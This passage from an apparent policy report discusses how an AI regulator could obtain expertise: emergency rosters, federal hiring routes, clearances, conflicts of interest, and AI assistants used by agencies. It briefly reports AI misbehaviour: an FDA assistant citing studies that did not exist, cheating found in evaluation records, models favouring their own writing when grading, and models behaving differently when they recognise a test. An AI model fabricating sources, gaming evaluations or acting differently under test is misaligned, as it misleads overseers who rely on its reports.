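### An emergency roster

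Secondments take months to arrange, but a government may need help within days if someone steals a powerful model or uses it to attack computer networks. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) examined how the US government could get that help. It found that most of the relevant experts work outside government, and that paying hundreds of them to wait for an emergency would be far too expensive. Three existing ways to hire people looked most useful.

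| Legal route | Who can join | Pay | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | The government and the employer agree on who pays | Excludes companies' employees |
| Expert or consultant | Anyone, including company employees | Up to about $163,000 a year in 2025, or nothing if the employer keeps paying | Cannot do the work of regular staff |
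| Schedule A | Varies, but often includes company employees | Standard federal scale, paid by the government | Some posts last only 30 to 60 days |

Even these faster routes usually take three to six months. The dispute over Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a specialist the government started hiring on the first day would probably have arrived long after it ended.

Security clearances add further delay. A Secret clearance takes several months, and access to the most sensitive Top Secret material takes six months to more than a year. Only American citizens can get a clearance, which excludes a significant share of the AI researchers in the United States. Past drug use can also count against an applicant, and agencies judge it by different standards.

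LawAI's most ambitious proposal is a national reserve corps. The government would choose the members, check their finances and give them clearances before any emergency. They would keep their normal jobs, train together and have legal protections like those of military reservists. LawAI considered several bodies that could host the corps, including NIST, which could draw on CAISI but has little experience of emergencies. A simpler option is to sign contracts with specialist organisations in advance, so that an agency could order work from them within weeks, or at most one to two months.

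Planning ahead does less to fix conflicts of interest. Employees of AI companies often own shares in them, and federal officials generally may not work on matters that affect their own finances. Few people would sell their shares for a few weeks of public service. American law relaxes some of these rules for people who serve only part of the year, and an agency can also keep them away from particular decisions. But temporary staff from AI companies would still expect to return to their employers afterwards.

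How much a borrowed expert's conflict of interest matters depends on the emergency. If criminals are using AI to attack a power grid, an engineer on leave from OpenAI probably wants the same outcome as the government. But if officials are deciding whether to withdraw an Anthropic model, OpenAI stands to gain customers from a withdrawal, and an engineer from Anthropic would be judging a colleague's work. For such decisions, the government would do better to borrow experts from universities, non-profits and national laboratories, though some of them also depend on developers for research money or access to models.

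### AI systems as regulators' assistants

American agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI in 2025, 69% more than the year before, according to Brookings. Many of these help with office work, but some regulators use AI to examine evidence. In June 2025 the FDA introduced Elsa, an assistant that summarises reports of side effects and compares drug labels. That October the US Patent Office began a trial in which an AI tool lists up to ten earlier documents relevant to an application before the examiner starts work. A tool like this might find some of the documents that hurried examiners miss, but the examiners would still have to decide whether the invention was obvious.

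Government testers also use AI to evaluate AI. UK AISI's evaluation software can use one model to grade another's answers, and CAISI has used an AI tool to search the records of earlier tests for signs of cheating. An AI agent can produce thousands of pages of records in a single evaluation, more than a small team could read closely.

FDA employees told CNN in July 2025 that Elsa, the agency's AI assistant, had cited studies that did not exist. A reviewer who knows the research can spot an invented study, but one who uses the assistant to make up for missing knowledge may not. Agencies have also been slow to document how they manage the risks of AI. Brookings found that they had left out some of the required information for more than 85% of the high-impact systems in use in 2025.

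The best AI assistants come from the companies that an AI regulator oversees, which is a further problem that the FDA doesn't have with Elsa. Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng found in 2024 that language models can recognise their own writing and tend to rate it above other text of similar quality. A model might therefore grade another model from the same developer too highly. Using a competitor's model instead could expose the first developer's secrets, unless the regulator ran it on computers that the competitor could not access.

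A regulator could also lose access to its AI assistant in a dispute with the supplier, much as parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5. Open models avoid this problem because the regulator can keep its own copy of the weights, but they are usually some months behind the best closed models.

Using AI assistants from two developers would help if the assistants made different mistakes. If each missed 20% of the faults in a set of safety documents and their errors were unrelated, both would miss only 4%. If similar training led them to miss the same faults, the second assistant would add nothing. Staff could check for this overlap by planting known faults in old documents and checking which ones each assistant missed. They would need to know enough to invent realistic faults, and would have to disguise the exercise, because some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

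### Does an agency need experts of its own?

American contracting guidance cited by LawAI tells agencies to keep enough expertise of their own to evaluate contractors' work and devise alternatives, so that contractors do not end up making the government's decisions. According to Physics Today's *The dream of a more science-savvy Congress refuses to die*, the National Academy of Public Administration similarly recommended giving congressional committees staff who understand science, to build Congress's "absorptive capacity", meaning its ability to take in and use outside knowledge.

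The Toyota inquiry suggests that officials need expertise more to understand advice than to choose an adviser. The Transportation Secretary didn't need technical training to ask NASA for help, but he then presented its cautious findings as proof that the electronics were not to blame. Choosing advisers is harder in AI, where no organisation has NASA's reputation and many of the best-known experts have ties to developers.

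Most members of Congress who used OTA's reports were not scientists, but the office's permanent staff chose the outside experts, compared their views and explained the results in terms legislators could use. This suggests that permanent experts can work in a separate body, as long as the officials who make the decision trust and consult it. The EU has put some of this expertise inside the regulator. By August 2026 the AI Office had filled its post of lead scientific adviser with Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

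Permanent experts don't help if nobody consults them. The SEC had specialists who would have known how to check Madoff's returns, and CAISI's testers had examined Fable before the Commerce Department restricted it. All this evidence comes from individual cases, because nobody has compared similar agencies that used the same advisers but had different numbers of permanent experts.

The cases also don't show how many permanent experts are enough, but the imaginary AI regulator with 150 employees gives some idea of the limits. It would be 138 testers and reviewers short if all five developers submitted a model in the same month. Filling the gap from an emergency roster would bring in three outsiders for every two permanent specialists. That might work if the outsiders had trained with the permanent staff and already knew the test systems, but otherwise the permanent staff would spend much of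 the month teaching them.
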